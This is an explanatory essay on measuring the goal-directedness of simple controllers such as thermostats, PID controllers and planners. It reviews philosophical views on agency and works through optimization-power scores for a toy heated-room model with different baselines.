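# Measuring how goal-directed simple controllers are

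## Why controllers are used to test measures of goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed, roughly speaking, when its behaviour steers events toward a particular outcome. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about which systems fit that description, and more recently AI researchers have tried to quantify goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives concern about harm from AI as one reason for doing so. Controllers, which read a sensor and set an actuator to keep some quantity near a target, make good test cases for these measures. A controller's mechanism is simple enough to write down in full and its designers can say exactly what it is for, yet people still disagree about whether it has a goal. Most of that disagreement has been about the household thermostat.

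### Feedback in a heated house

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, opens with the example of a house heated by a gas furnace. The temperature the occupants choose is the setpoint. A sensor inside the thermostat measures the room temperature, and the difference between that and the setpoint is the error. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace, which is the actuator, supplies heat. Heat also leaks out through the walls and roof, and it leaks faster when it is windy or a door is open. This leak is the disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the controlled quantity away from the setpoint.

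In the textbook's example, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat's setpoint changes from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace heats the room slightly past 65°F, and the thermostat shuts it off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace turns on again, and the cycle repeats. A thermostat like this, with only two outputs (on and off), is called a bang-bang controller.

"Feedback" refers to the loop in which the furnace changes the temperature, the temperature changes the sensor reading, and the reading determines what the furnace does next. Pearson illustrates the effect of feedback with a car's cruise control. In the simplified car, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes off 5 mph. If the device sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, without feedback from the speedometer, the hill slows a car set to 65 mph down to 60. If the throttle angle is instead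 ten times the difference between desired and actual speed, the same hill slows the car by only 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph.

On a level road, the car without feedback travels at exactly 65 mph, while the car with feedback settles at about 64.4 mph. Anyone who watched the two cars only on level road would conclude that the car that doesn't use its speedometer was better at holding 65. The advantage of feedback shows up on the hill. A measure based on a single result in easy conditions can therefore miss the feedback that makes a system a controller.

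### The dispute over thermostats

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The third, the "intentional stance", is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. This strategy works on people nearly all the time, and on chess computers. It also works, to a lesser extent, on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really does have beliefs and desires. Adopting the stance is a choice, but whether its predictions come true is an objective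 fact.

This seems to count everything as having goals. Dennett considers ascribing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. The reply is that the desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to match. On this view, an ascribed goal counts only if it improves prediction.

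Attributing beliefs to a thermostat gains us very little. As Dennett admits, an engineer can follow the mechanism without any talk of belief. The beliefs are hardly about heat, either, since the same switch wired to other parts could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As the device gains eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel, it becomes harder to move to another job. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which such a device starts to represent the world, only differences of degree, some of them enormous. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to look for a scale of goal-directedness.

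*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) argues that a thermostat is hard to classify as an agent or a device because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain the stone's curved path. At the other extreme is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which picks moves without any search when it runs on its own. Describing its mechanism takes a huge table of numbers, but describing its goal takes only a few words.

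Some of Dennett's allies would not attribute goals to a thermostat. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would allow talk of goals only where it unifies episodes that have nothing else in common. An animal seeking food responds to many different cues with many different movements, and "getting food" may be the only thing that connects them. An animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical does not qualify, because the stimulus and response are enough to account for its behavior. A thermostat seems much more like this second animal. Bennett accepts that talk of goals can be more or less justified, but adds that in some cases it is not justified at all.

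A different objection concerns where the goal comes from. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that returning to a preferred state is not enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer can confer agency just by picking out a preferred state, the concept no longer separates norms that a system generates for itself from functions that someone else imposes on it. A user or designer assigns the thermostat its function, and holding a room at 20°C does nothing to keep the thermostat in repair. The parts of an organism, by contrast, help to maintain the organism that keeps them working.

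López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate goal-directedness from agency, and say a system can be goal-directed without being an agent. But they tie goal-directedness to the system maintaining its own viability, so a thermostat would presumably not count as goal-directed either. They disagree with Dennett partly because he asks whether a goal helps to predict the behaviour, while they ask whose goal it is. A measure that uses only room temperatures and heater settings can be used to assess prediction and steering, but not whose goal it is, because two devices could produce identical records even if their goals had different origins.

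Other verdicts depend on where one draws the system's boundary. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its behaviour if suitably informed that its actions now had different consequences. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if somebody altered the heater, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a verdict on agency depends on the choice of boundary and causal variables, and on the standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. If the standard is loose enough, even a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20° has that temperature as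 its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

That conclusion seems too strong for this purpose. Different choices of boundary, goal and standard of comparison will give different scores. But once someone has stated those choices, a controller's score follows by calculation, and anyone can check it. The frame-dependence argument does rule out quoting a score without saying which choices went into it.

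### Five measures

Here is each measure in a sentence.

- Optimization power, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is the improbability, without the controller, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.
- The frozen-controller comparison sets the effect of a disturbance when the controller can respond against its effect when someone holds the controller's actions to what they would have been anyway.
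- Breadth of disturbances rejected, which draws on Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), is the range of pushes, in kind and in size, from which the system still returns to its target.
- Agent-or-device inference, from Orseau and colleagues, is the probability, given a record of behaviour, that the system is better described by a goal it optimises than by a direct rule from inputs to outputs.
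- Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from MacDermott and colleagues, is how much better one predicts a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at some level of competence, than by assuming random action.

A policy here is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's action for each thing it can observe. Agent-or-device inference and MEG are attempts to make Dennett's idea exact. The frozen-controller comparison and the breadth of disturbances are closer to the cruise-control example, since both depend on what happens when something disturbs the system. The five measures also differ in what is needed to compute them.

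| Measure | Stated goal? | Baseline? | Experiments on the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Yes, a ranking of outcomes | Yes, the spread of outcomes without control | No, given the outcome and the baseline |
| Frozen-controller comparison | No, only a quantity to watch | Yes, the run with frozen actions | Yes, or a model that can stand in for them |
| Breadth of disturbances rejected | Yes, a set of target states | No | Yes, many |
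| Agent-or-device inference | No single goal, but a list of candidates | No, the rival is a device description | No, a record of behaviour is enough |
| MEG | Yes, or a class of candidate goals | Yes, uniformly random action | No, given the policy or a record, and a causal model |

A baseline is harder to choose for a controller than for a search algorithm. *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts controllers with search algorithms, which try out many candidates and keep the best. One can compare the algorithm's pick with a random draw from the same candidates. A controller takes a single path through the world, so the alternatives are all hypothetical, and whoever measures it has to decide what "no control" would have meant. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution of outcomes, which can represent what happens if nobody acts or under some default action. For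 a heated room, the default could be a furnace that stays off, one that runs all day, or one that somebody switches by tossing a coin. On a cold night, these defaults give three different distributions of temperature, and the same thermostat would get a different optimization power against each.

### Entropy, bits and nats

Optimization power and MEG are both measured in units of information. A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1. A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 1/2, and a fair die has six, each with probability 1/6. The standard measure of an outcome's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rarer outcomes are more surprising. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and a six on a fair die has a surprise of −log₂(1/6) = 2.58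 bits. With natural logarithms (base e, about 2.718), the unit is the nat, and the same two values are 0.69 and 1.79 nats, so one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Entropy is the average surprise over the whole distribution, H = −Σ p log p. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the fair die 2.58 bits, because all the outcomes of each are equally surprising. A bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since the outcome is certain.

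Optimization power measures how unlikely chance is to produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If high numbers are good and somebody sets a die to five, a fair roll would do at least as well one time in three, which gives 1.58 bits. MEG measures how much knowing a policy's goal improves predictions of its actions, on average. A bang-bang controller has two possible outputs at each step, so a person with no idea how it works can do no better than treat it as a fair coin, with an average log loss of 0.69 nats a step. A person who foresees every switch has a loss of zero, so knowing the controller's goal can improve the prediction by at most 0.69 nats a step. For a heater with six power levels, the maximum is 1.79 nats. MacDermott and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and note that larger decision problems leave room for higher scores. This makes it harder to compare controllers,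 since a device with more settings can score higher without steering better.

### The order people expect

Asked to rank heating controllers by how goal-directed they are, many people would probably put the bang-bang thermostat at the bottom, the PID controller in the middle and the planner at the top. A PID controller's output is a weighted sum of the present error, the error's running total and its rate of change. A planner uses a model to choose the action with the best predicted result. This ranking is informal, and the closest published versions are Dennett's series of increasingly sophisticated thermostats and a scale in *Selection vs Control* that runs from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs.

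There are reasons for this order, but they concern the inside of the device, and most of the five measures use only behaviour or its effects. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not an agent because it only compares the temperature with the setpoint. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. A planner does evaluate alternatives, at least in the sense that it computes the predicted result of each. But if a well-tuned PID controller holds the room as steadily as a planner does, it is hard to see why a measure based on temperatures should score the planner higher. *Selection vs Control* itself describes a hypothetical measure of "control power" that would give thermostat-like devices high scores even if they did no searching.

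The open questions are whether any of the five measures ranks bang-bang, PID and planner in that order, and whether a good measure should. No published study seems to have run all five on the same set of controllers, and scores from different papers can't answer these questions because the tasks and baselines differ. The comparison needs the same room, controllers and disturbances for every measure.

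## Setting up the test room and the controllers

The test room has one changing quantity, its temperature relative to the setpoint. Six controllers take turns running its heater. No published study gives figures for this room, so the figures below are calculated from the definitions, with the arithmetic shown.

### The test room

Time advances in equal steps, and at each step the temperature follows

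x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + d(t).

Here x(t) is the error at step t, and a positive x means the room is too warm. The controller reads x(t) and sets u(t), which is positive for heating and negative for cooling. The disturbance d(t) arrives after the controller has acted. In a real house it would include draughts and heat from people, lights, appliances and the sun. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) lists these four heat sources. The 0.9 means that heat flow through the walls shrinks any error by a tenth at each step.

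Engineers who study heating and electricity demand use very similar models. *Aggregate Flexibility of Thermostatically Controlled Loads using Generalized Polymatroids* (Mukhi and Abate, 2025) starts with an outdoor temperature and the power of a cooling device, then changes variables to get x(t) = a x(t−1) + u(t), which is the test room without its disturbance. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in the Smart Grid* (2014) also includes a random noise term. The constant a equals exp(−Δt/RC), where Δt is the length of a step, R is the resistance of the walls to heat flow and C is the room's heat capacity. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) uses R = 2 °C per kW and C = 1.8 kWh per °C for an air-conditioned room. This makes RC 3.6 hours, so a = 0.9 would correspond to a step of −ln(0.9) × 3.6 hours, or about 23 minutes.

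After the change of variables, u = 0 means that the furnace runs at the steady output that balances the average heat loss, not that it is off. The room therefore drifts back to the setpoint if left alone. A real house with its furnace off on a winter night would drift toward the outdoor temperature instead.

Suppose the room starts 2 degrees too warm, the controller does nothing, and the next three disturbances are +0.5, −1 and +0.3. Then

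- x(1) = 0.9 × 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.30
- x(2) = 0.9 × 2.30 + 0 − 1 = 1.07
- x(3) = 0.9 × 1.07 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.26

### The six controllers

The table gives each controller's rule and the errors it produces from the same start with the same three disturbances.

| Controller | Rule | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | u = 0 | 2.30 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| Bang-bang | u = −1 above the setpoint, +1 below | 1.30 | −0.83 | 0.55 |
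| P | u = −0.4x | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| PI | u = −0.4x − 0.1S, where S is the running total of x | 1.30 | −0.68 | −0.30 |
| Planner | u = −0.9x | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| Planner with a perfect forecast | u = −0.9x − d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Off" ignores its sensor, so strictly it isn't a controller at all. It is there for comparison.

The P controller pushes back in proportion to the present error. Its weakness, as Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems*, is that it generally leaves some error. If someone leaves a heater on in the test room and d stays at +1, the P controller settles where x = 0.5x + 1, which is 2 degrees too warm. Some error remains because the controller must keep cooling to offset the heater, and it cools only when the room is too warm.

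The PI controller adds the running total, S, to fix this. While the room is too warm, S grows and the cooling increases, until S reaches 10 and the term 0.1S exactly cancels the push. The error is then zero. S has to include the present error, x(t), because leaving it out until the next step gives a different and less steady controller.

The planner's rule comes from a calculation. Its model of the room is the equation above, and it chooses u to minimise the expected squared error one step later:

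E[x(t+1)²] = E[(0.9x + u + d)²] = (0.9x + u)² + 2(0.9x + u)E[d] + E[d²].

The disturbances average zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of d, which the planner can't affect. That leaves (0.9x + u)², which reaches its minimum of zero when u = −0.9x. Engineers call this minimum variance control. *Adaptive Control* (2024) traces its original formulation to Åström and Wittenmark in 1973. Looking further ahead would change nothing, since the heater has no limits, energy use isn't penalized, and the planner can already cancel the whole predicted error at every step.

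The sixth controller knows d(t) before it acts. It subtracts the disturbance as well, so the error is zero from the first step onward.

### How steadily each controller holds the room

Three steps are too few to judge the controllers by, so for the long run we draw each d(t) independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each controller keeps the average error at zero, so the variance of x equals the average squared error.

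The P controller shows how to work it out. Substituting u = −0.4x into the room equation gives

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.4x(t) + d(t) = 0.5x(t) + d(t).

The error x(t) depends only on disturbances before d(t), so the two terms on the right are independent and their variances add. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four. Writing V(t) for the variance of x(t),

V(t+1) = 0.25V(t) + 1.

If the room starts at the setpoint, the variance goes 0, 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 and then hardly changes. In the long run V(t+1) and V(t) are equal, so V = 0.25V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.75 = 1.33. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Autoregressive process* derives the general version. If a fraction φ of the error remains after each step, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − φ²). With the controller off, φ is 0.9 and the variance is 1/0.19 = 5.26. The planner has φ = 0, so its variance is 1.

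PI takes a little more work because of its memory. Subtracting each step's equation from the next removes the running total and leaves

x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) + d(t) − d(t−1).

Let K be the average product of two successive errors. Multiplying the equation by x(t) and averaging gives 1.5K = 1.4V − 1, and squaring both sides and averaging gives 1.4K = 1.21V − 0.8. Solving these two equations gives V = 1.38. If the running total leaves out the present error, the same method gives V = 1.61.

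The bang-bang controller has no such simple solution, because its output jumps. Squaring its equation and averaging gives V = 0.81V + 2 − 1.8E|x|, which involves the average size of the error, E|x|, as well as the variance, V. If x follows a bell curve, E|x| is 0.80√V, and then V = 1.44. The errors nearly follow a bell curve. Starting from a bell curve with that variance, one step of the rule produces a distribution whose fourth moment (the average of x⁴) is within 0.1% of a bell curve's.

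| Controller | Long-run variance of x | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| Bang-bang | about 1.44 | 1.20 |
| PI | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| P | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Planner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Planner with a perfect forecast | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having any feedback. The crude bang-bang rule removes 73% of the variance, whereas the planner removes 81%. PI does slightly worse than P because these disturbances have no lasting component for its running total to correct, so it mostly adds outdated information.

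No controller that learns of d only afterwards can get the variance below 1. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* (2022) makes the same point about minimum variance control in general, where the output ideally consists only of the unpredictable noise. The drop from 1 to 0 therefore comes entirely from better information, not better planning. A forecast that accounted for half the variance of d would leave the planner with a variance of 0.5.

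### The missing D term

A full PID controller also has a D term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. PI control makes no prediction, but Åström and Murray describe the D term as a kind of prediction. Adding it to a P controller is equivalent to applying P control to a future error, which the controller estimates by extending the recent trend in a straight line.

Suppose the P controller gains a D term of −0.3 times the latest change in x, which is close to the best weight available. The room then follows x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.3x(t−1) + d(t), and the variance falls from 1.33 to 1.20. Raising the P weight from 0.4 to 0.9 instead lowers the variance to 1.00 and reproduces the planner's rule exactly. With that P weight, any D term increases the variance, because the present error already contains all the past information that bears on the next one. This would not hold in a room whose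 radiator kept giving off heat after its valve closed, because the current temperature alone would no longer contain all of that information.

Åström and Murray name temperature control as a typical case where a D term can help, since temperature sensors have little noise for it to amplify. But D terms are still rare in industry. In a survey they cite of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers were PI and 3.7% were PID, so PI can represent the whole PID family in the test room.

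### Dead bands in real thermostats

The test room's bang-bang controller switches whenever x changes sign. A household thermostat that did this would switch on and off constantly near the setpoint and wear out the equipment. Manufacturers prevent this with a dead band, a range around the setpoint in which the device stays on if it was on and off if it was off. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. *A Geometric Approach to Aggregate Flexibility Modeling of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2016) gives the rule for a cooling device, which turns on at the upper threshold, turns off at the lower one and otherwise keeps its last state.

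*Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* gives a worked example with a setpoint of 20 °C, thresholds of 19.25 and 20.75 °C, and an outside temperature of 32 °C. The air conditioner cools the room for 20 minutes, stays off for 27 minutes while the room warms up, and then starts again.

At exactly 20 °C this air conditioner may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room last reached. A policy for a thermostat with a dead band therefore needs the device's last setting as one of its inputs. The dead band also reduces accuracy somewhat. With thresholds at ±1 in the hand-worked run, the bang-bang controller would still be cooling at x = −0.83, and the next error would be −1.45 instead of 0.55. The test-room version has no dead band, so its action depends on x alone.

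### Planning in real buildings

Model predictive control (MPC) is the engineering version of the planner. Sanfelice and Altın (2026), in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, trace it to industrial problems of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The controller uses a model to predict the effects of different sequences of actions, picks the best sequence, carries out only its first action, and then plans again from the new reading.

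*Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (Schilt, Meister and Schuetz, 2026) simulates this for a two-storey house in Zurich. The planner looked 12 hours ahead in 10-minute steps, so each plan contained 72 heating powers, all between 0 and 10 kW. Its internal model had one temperature, like the test room, plus a term for sunshine. The simulated house was more detailed, so the predictions were never quite right, but the controller could correct for this by replanning every 10 minutes. The setpoint dropped from 20 to 18 °C at night and rose again at 6 a.m. A controller that looks ahead can start heating before the rise, which none of the test-room controllers could do.

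Actuator limits are another reason to plan over many steps. A planner can account for them in advance, whereas a plain PI controller doesn't include them. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car with PI cruise control meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle is fully open, but the running total keeps growing because the car is still too slow. The car then overshoots its target speed and doesn't settle until about 35 seconds after reaching the hill. Engineers call this windup, and it needs a separate fix.

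MPC in homes also uses forecasts. The version in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) predicts the weather, electricity prices and the energy use of appliances it doesn't control. Such forecasts are useful but imperfect, so real planners fall somewhere between the last two controllers in the test room.

### Choices to fix before measuring

Six choices need settling before anyone computes a score, including the boundary and the goal that Abel and colleagues discuss.

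- System boundary: here it goes around the rule that turns x into u, with the heater and the room outside. If it took in the room as well, even "off" would return to the setpoint after any push, since the walls alone shrink an error of 2 to 0.70 in ten steps. The controller would be getting credit for the building.
- Goal variable: the squared error, x². It is easy to pick the wrong variable for a device one didn't design. Schilt and colleagues also ran a planner that minimised squared heating power while keeping the temperature within limits. It used 603 kWh over six days, against 590 kWh for the planner that tracked the setpoint. Their likely explanation is that squaring penalises short bursts of high power, so the planner avoided them even though this took more energy in total. Anyone who assumed that its goal was to save energy would have scored it on the wrong thing.
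- Baseline: u = 0, with a variance of 5.26. A heater that switches between +1 and −1 by coin toss adds its own randomness and doubles the variance to 10.5. A heater stuck at +1 leaves the room 10 degrees too warm on average, and against that baseline almost any controller looks superb.
- Disturbances: independent random pushes with variance 1, unless a test calls for something else. With no disturbances and a start exactly at the setpoint, "off" scores perfectly. The bang-bang controller comes last, because it has no zero setting and ends up swinging between about +0.53 and −0.53.
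- Time window: the long run, unless a test specifies a shorter one. Anyone who checked the hand-worked run only after the second step would prefer the P controller, with an error of −0.25, to the planner, with −1.00. This was luck. The P controller had left the room warmer, and the next disturbance happened to be a cold one.
- Resolution of the sensor and actuator: exact readings, and for every controller except bang-bang, any output it asks for. A record that noted only "heating" or "cooling" would make the bang-bang, P and planner rules indistinguishable, since all three cool whenever the room is too warm and heat whenever it is too cold. The actuator's range matters too. The planner asks for more than one unit of heating or cooling about 27% of the time, which the bang-bang controller can never supply. Limiting the planner to ±1 raises its variance to about 1.12, if one again assumes a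 bell curve and adds the average square of whatever part of 0.9x the heater can't cancel. That is still well below 1.44, so most of the bang-bang controller's disadvantage comes from having no small settings.

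## Computing optimization power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes. A system's optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If there are eight possible outcomes and a system brings about the second best, two of the eight rank at least as high, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. An outcome in the top millionth of the ranking scores about 20 bits.

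Counting doesn't work in the test room, because temperature varies continuously. Measuring lengths on the temperature scale instead makes the score depend on the range chosen. If every error from −10 to +10 degrees counts equally, an error of 0.67 degrees scores 3.89 bits. Widening the range to ±20 degrees raises the score for the same error to 4.89 bits, although nothing in the room has changed.

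MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, replace the count with the default distribution, the chance of each outcome if the system doesn't act. The score of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default probability. Two bits now means that the default would have done at least as well one time in four. This fits Yudkowsky's own gloss on the measure, as the surprise a person would feel at the outcome if they believed no optimizer was around.

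### One score worked through

In the test room, a smaller absolute error is better. The default is the room with the controller off, where errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.294. Computing the score for the planner's median error takes four steps.

1. Half the readings from any bell curve centred on zero lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. The planner's standard deviation is 1, so its median absolute error is 0.6745.
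2. Measured against the room left off, that is 0.6745/2.294 = 0.294 standard deviations.
3. A bell curve has 23.1% of its area within 0.294 standard deviations of its centre, so the room left off does at least this well 23.1% of the time.
4. The score is −log₂(0.231) = 2.11 bits.

For the other controllers, only the standard deviation in the first step changes. The last column shows the average score over all readings, discussed below.

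| Controller | Median absolute error | Chance that "off" does as well | Score of the median error (bits) | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.55 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Bang-bang | 0.81 | 27.6% | about 1.86 | about 2.24 |
| PI | 0.79 | 27.0% | 1.89 | 2.27 |
| P | 0.78 | 26.6% | 1.91 | 2.29 |
| Planner | 0.67 | 23.1% | 2.11 | 2.48 |

Among the working controllers, the planner has the most optimization power and the bang-bang controller the least, but they differ by only a quarter of a bit. Switching from no control to the crudest control adds more than three times that amount.

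*On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) discusses how statisticians make such numbers concrete by comparing them to coin tosses. A result with s bits of surprise is as surprising as getting s heads in s tosses of a fair coin. The planner's typical result is therefore slightly more surprising than two heads in a row, though this comparison doesn't settle whether two bits is a lot.

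The table omits the planner with a perfect forecast because its score is infinite. Its error is exactly zero, and the uncontrolled room has zero probability of matching that, so the logarithm grows without limit. A real thermometer would cap the score. If it reads to the nearest tenth of a degree, a measured error of zero means the true error is within 0.05 degrees, which scores 5.85 bits. With a thermometer that reads to the nearest hundredth, the same controller scores 9.17 bits. Beyond a certain quality of control, the score depends mostly on the thermometer's precision.

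### Luck, and the score for doing nothing

With the controller off, the room can still be within 0.1 degrees of the setpoint by chance. The probability of an error that small is 3.5%, so the reading scores 4.85 bits, more than twice the planner's typical 2.11. By the definition of the score, 23% of readings with the controller off score at least 2.11 bits. A single reading is therefore weak evidence about a controller, and the scores have to be averaged over many readings.

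Another problem with averaging is that doing nothing scores 1.44 bits on average instead of zero. When the baseline itself produces the outcomes, a tenth of them fall in its best tenth, half in its best half, and so on. The probability inside the logarithm is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of −log₂ over that range is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

In statistical terms, optimization power is minus the logarithm of a p-value for the hypothesis that nobody is controlling the room, where the p-value is the probability under that hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020) gives the average of this quantity as 1 nat, or 1.443 bits, when the hypothesis is true and the p-value is valid. Subtracting 1.44 bits from the average scores leaves 0.80 bits for the bang-bang controller and 1.04 for the planner.

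One can also average the outcomes before scoring them. For example, runs can be ranked by their average squared error over ten readings, taken 50 steps apart so that they are nearly independent. The planner's ten squared errors typically add up to 9.34, which is 1.77 after dividing by the baseline variance of 5.26. Under the standard distribution for a sum of ten squared bell-curve readings (chi-squared with ten degrees of freedom), the chance of a total that low is 0.22%, or 8.8 bits. The P controller scores 7.1, PI 6.9 and bang-bang about 6.6, while a typical run with the controller off still scores 1. A run rarely keeps its average error this low over ten readings by luck. However, a controller's score now grows with the number of readings, so readers need to know that number to interpret it.

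Some newer measures are defined so that doing nothing scores zero. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) defines one for systems that generate strings of symbols. It takes a set of valid outputs that the baseline produces with a small probability δ, divides the system's own probability of landing in that set by δ, and subtracts 1. In the test room, a comparable set is the band around the setpoint that contains 10% of baseline outcomes, which is ±0.29 degrees. The planner lands in it 22.7% of the time and scores 1.27. The bang-bang controller scores about 0.9. A heater switched between +1 and −1 by coin toss lands there only 7% of the time and scores −0.29, which is negative because the heater does worse than the baseline. Optimization power is never negative, so the same heater's median error scores about 0.6 bits, and one can tell that it does worse than doing nothing only by comparing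 that score with the 1.00 for "off".

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as an input, a number k ≥ 0. At k = 0 the distribution of outcomes is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the most valuable outcomes. One way to do this is to multiply the test room's bell curve by e^(−kx²), which changes the variance from 5.26 to 1/(0.19 + 2k). A controller that produces variance V therefore has k = (1/V − 0.19)/2. This gives k = 0.41 for the planner, 0.28 for the P controller and 0.25 for the bang-bang controller. The definition also allows other ways of concentrating probability, and each would put these controllers on a different scale.

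### What the baseline changes

The planner's median score rises from 2.11 to 2.60 bits, with no change in its behaviour, when the baseline is a heater switched by coin toss instead of one left off. The random switching doubles the baseline variance, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 and the probability of a narrow band around the setpoint falls by about the same factor. This adds roughly half a bit to every controller's score, including "off", which rises from 1.00 to 1.45.

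Removing the furnace altogether has a far larger effect. On a night 20 degrees colder than the setpoint, a room with no heat drifts toward the outdoor temperature, and the planner's median error scores about 56 bits against that baseline. The "off" setting, in which the test room's furnace runs at a steady output without using its sensor, scores about 51, so nearly all of the planner's apparent skill would come from having a furnace.

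The choice of baseline doesn't change the order of the controllers. A smaller error never scores worse than a larger one, so sorting controllers by the score of their median error is the same as sorting them by the median error itself. In a single room with a single goal, the baseline sets the size of the scores and the gaps between them. It matters much more when comparing controllers in different buildings, because the comparison then depends on two baselines, and either can dominate the result.

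### Selection and control

The baseline is a problem for controllers because their alternatives are hypothetical, while a search algorithm has real candidates to compare. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls this kind of search "selection" and contrasts it with control. In selection, early candidates don't affect the quality of later ones, and only the final choice counts.

Demski's main example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. It makes one flight, each steering decision changes which positions it can reach next, and it gets full information about the outcome only when it's too late to use it. The target it hits counts as "small" only in comparison with hypothetical flights that didn't happen.

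The same limitation applies to a heating controller. The temperature record shows what the planner did on a particular evening, but not what would have happened that evening with the planner off, so the 23.1% in the worked example came from the equation for the room.

In practice, one can measure what would happen without the controller instead of guessing. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagines a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would have a 1-in-2048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. Anyone uneasy about imagined alternatives can treat this as a controlled experiment by setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once. For a heating system, one could record the temperature for some weeks at a fixed output. This gives a measured distribution, provided that the weather and the occupants' habits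 are similar to those when the controller is running.

The observer also has to supply the goal, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the setpoint is 2 degrees higher than it is. The planner with a perfect forecast keeps the room exactly at the true setpoint, so by the observer's standard it is always 2 degrees off. With the controller off, the room does at least as well whenever it is between 0 and 4 degrees above the true setpoint, which happens 46% of the time. Although it is the best controller, the planner therefore scores only 1.12 bits, barely more than the median for doing nothing.

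Some systems are both selectors and controllers. As Demski points out, a controller with a search inside it can be judged by how well it picks options within its own model, or by how well it does in the world. The test room's planner always finds the best heater setting according to its model, so as a selector from a continuous range of settings it has an unlimited score. If the model is wrong, and has the walls removing half of any error at each step instead of a tenth, the planner chooses u = −0.5x. Its selector score is still unlimited, because that score doesn't depend on the actual temperature. In the actual room, 40% of each error remains, the variance is 1.19, and the score of the median error falls from 2.11 to 1.99 bits.

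### Easy actions with high scores

Another participant in that discussion objects that the measure ignores difficulty. If one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but the first press scores vastly more bits of optimization power. A heating equivalent would be a wall panel with one button that starts the planner and another that leaves the heater off.

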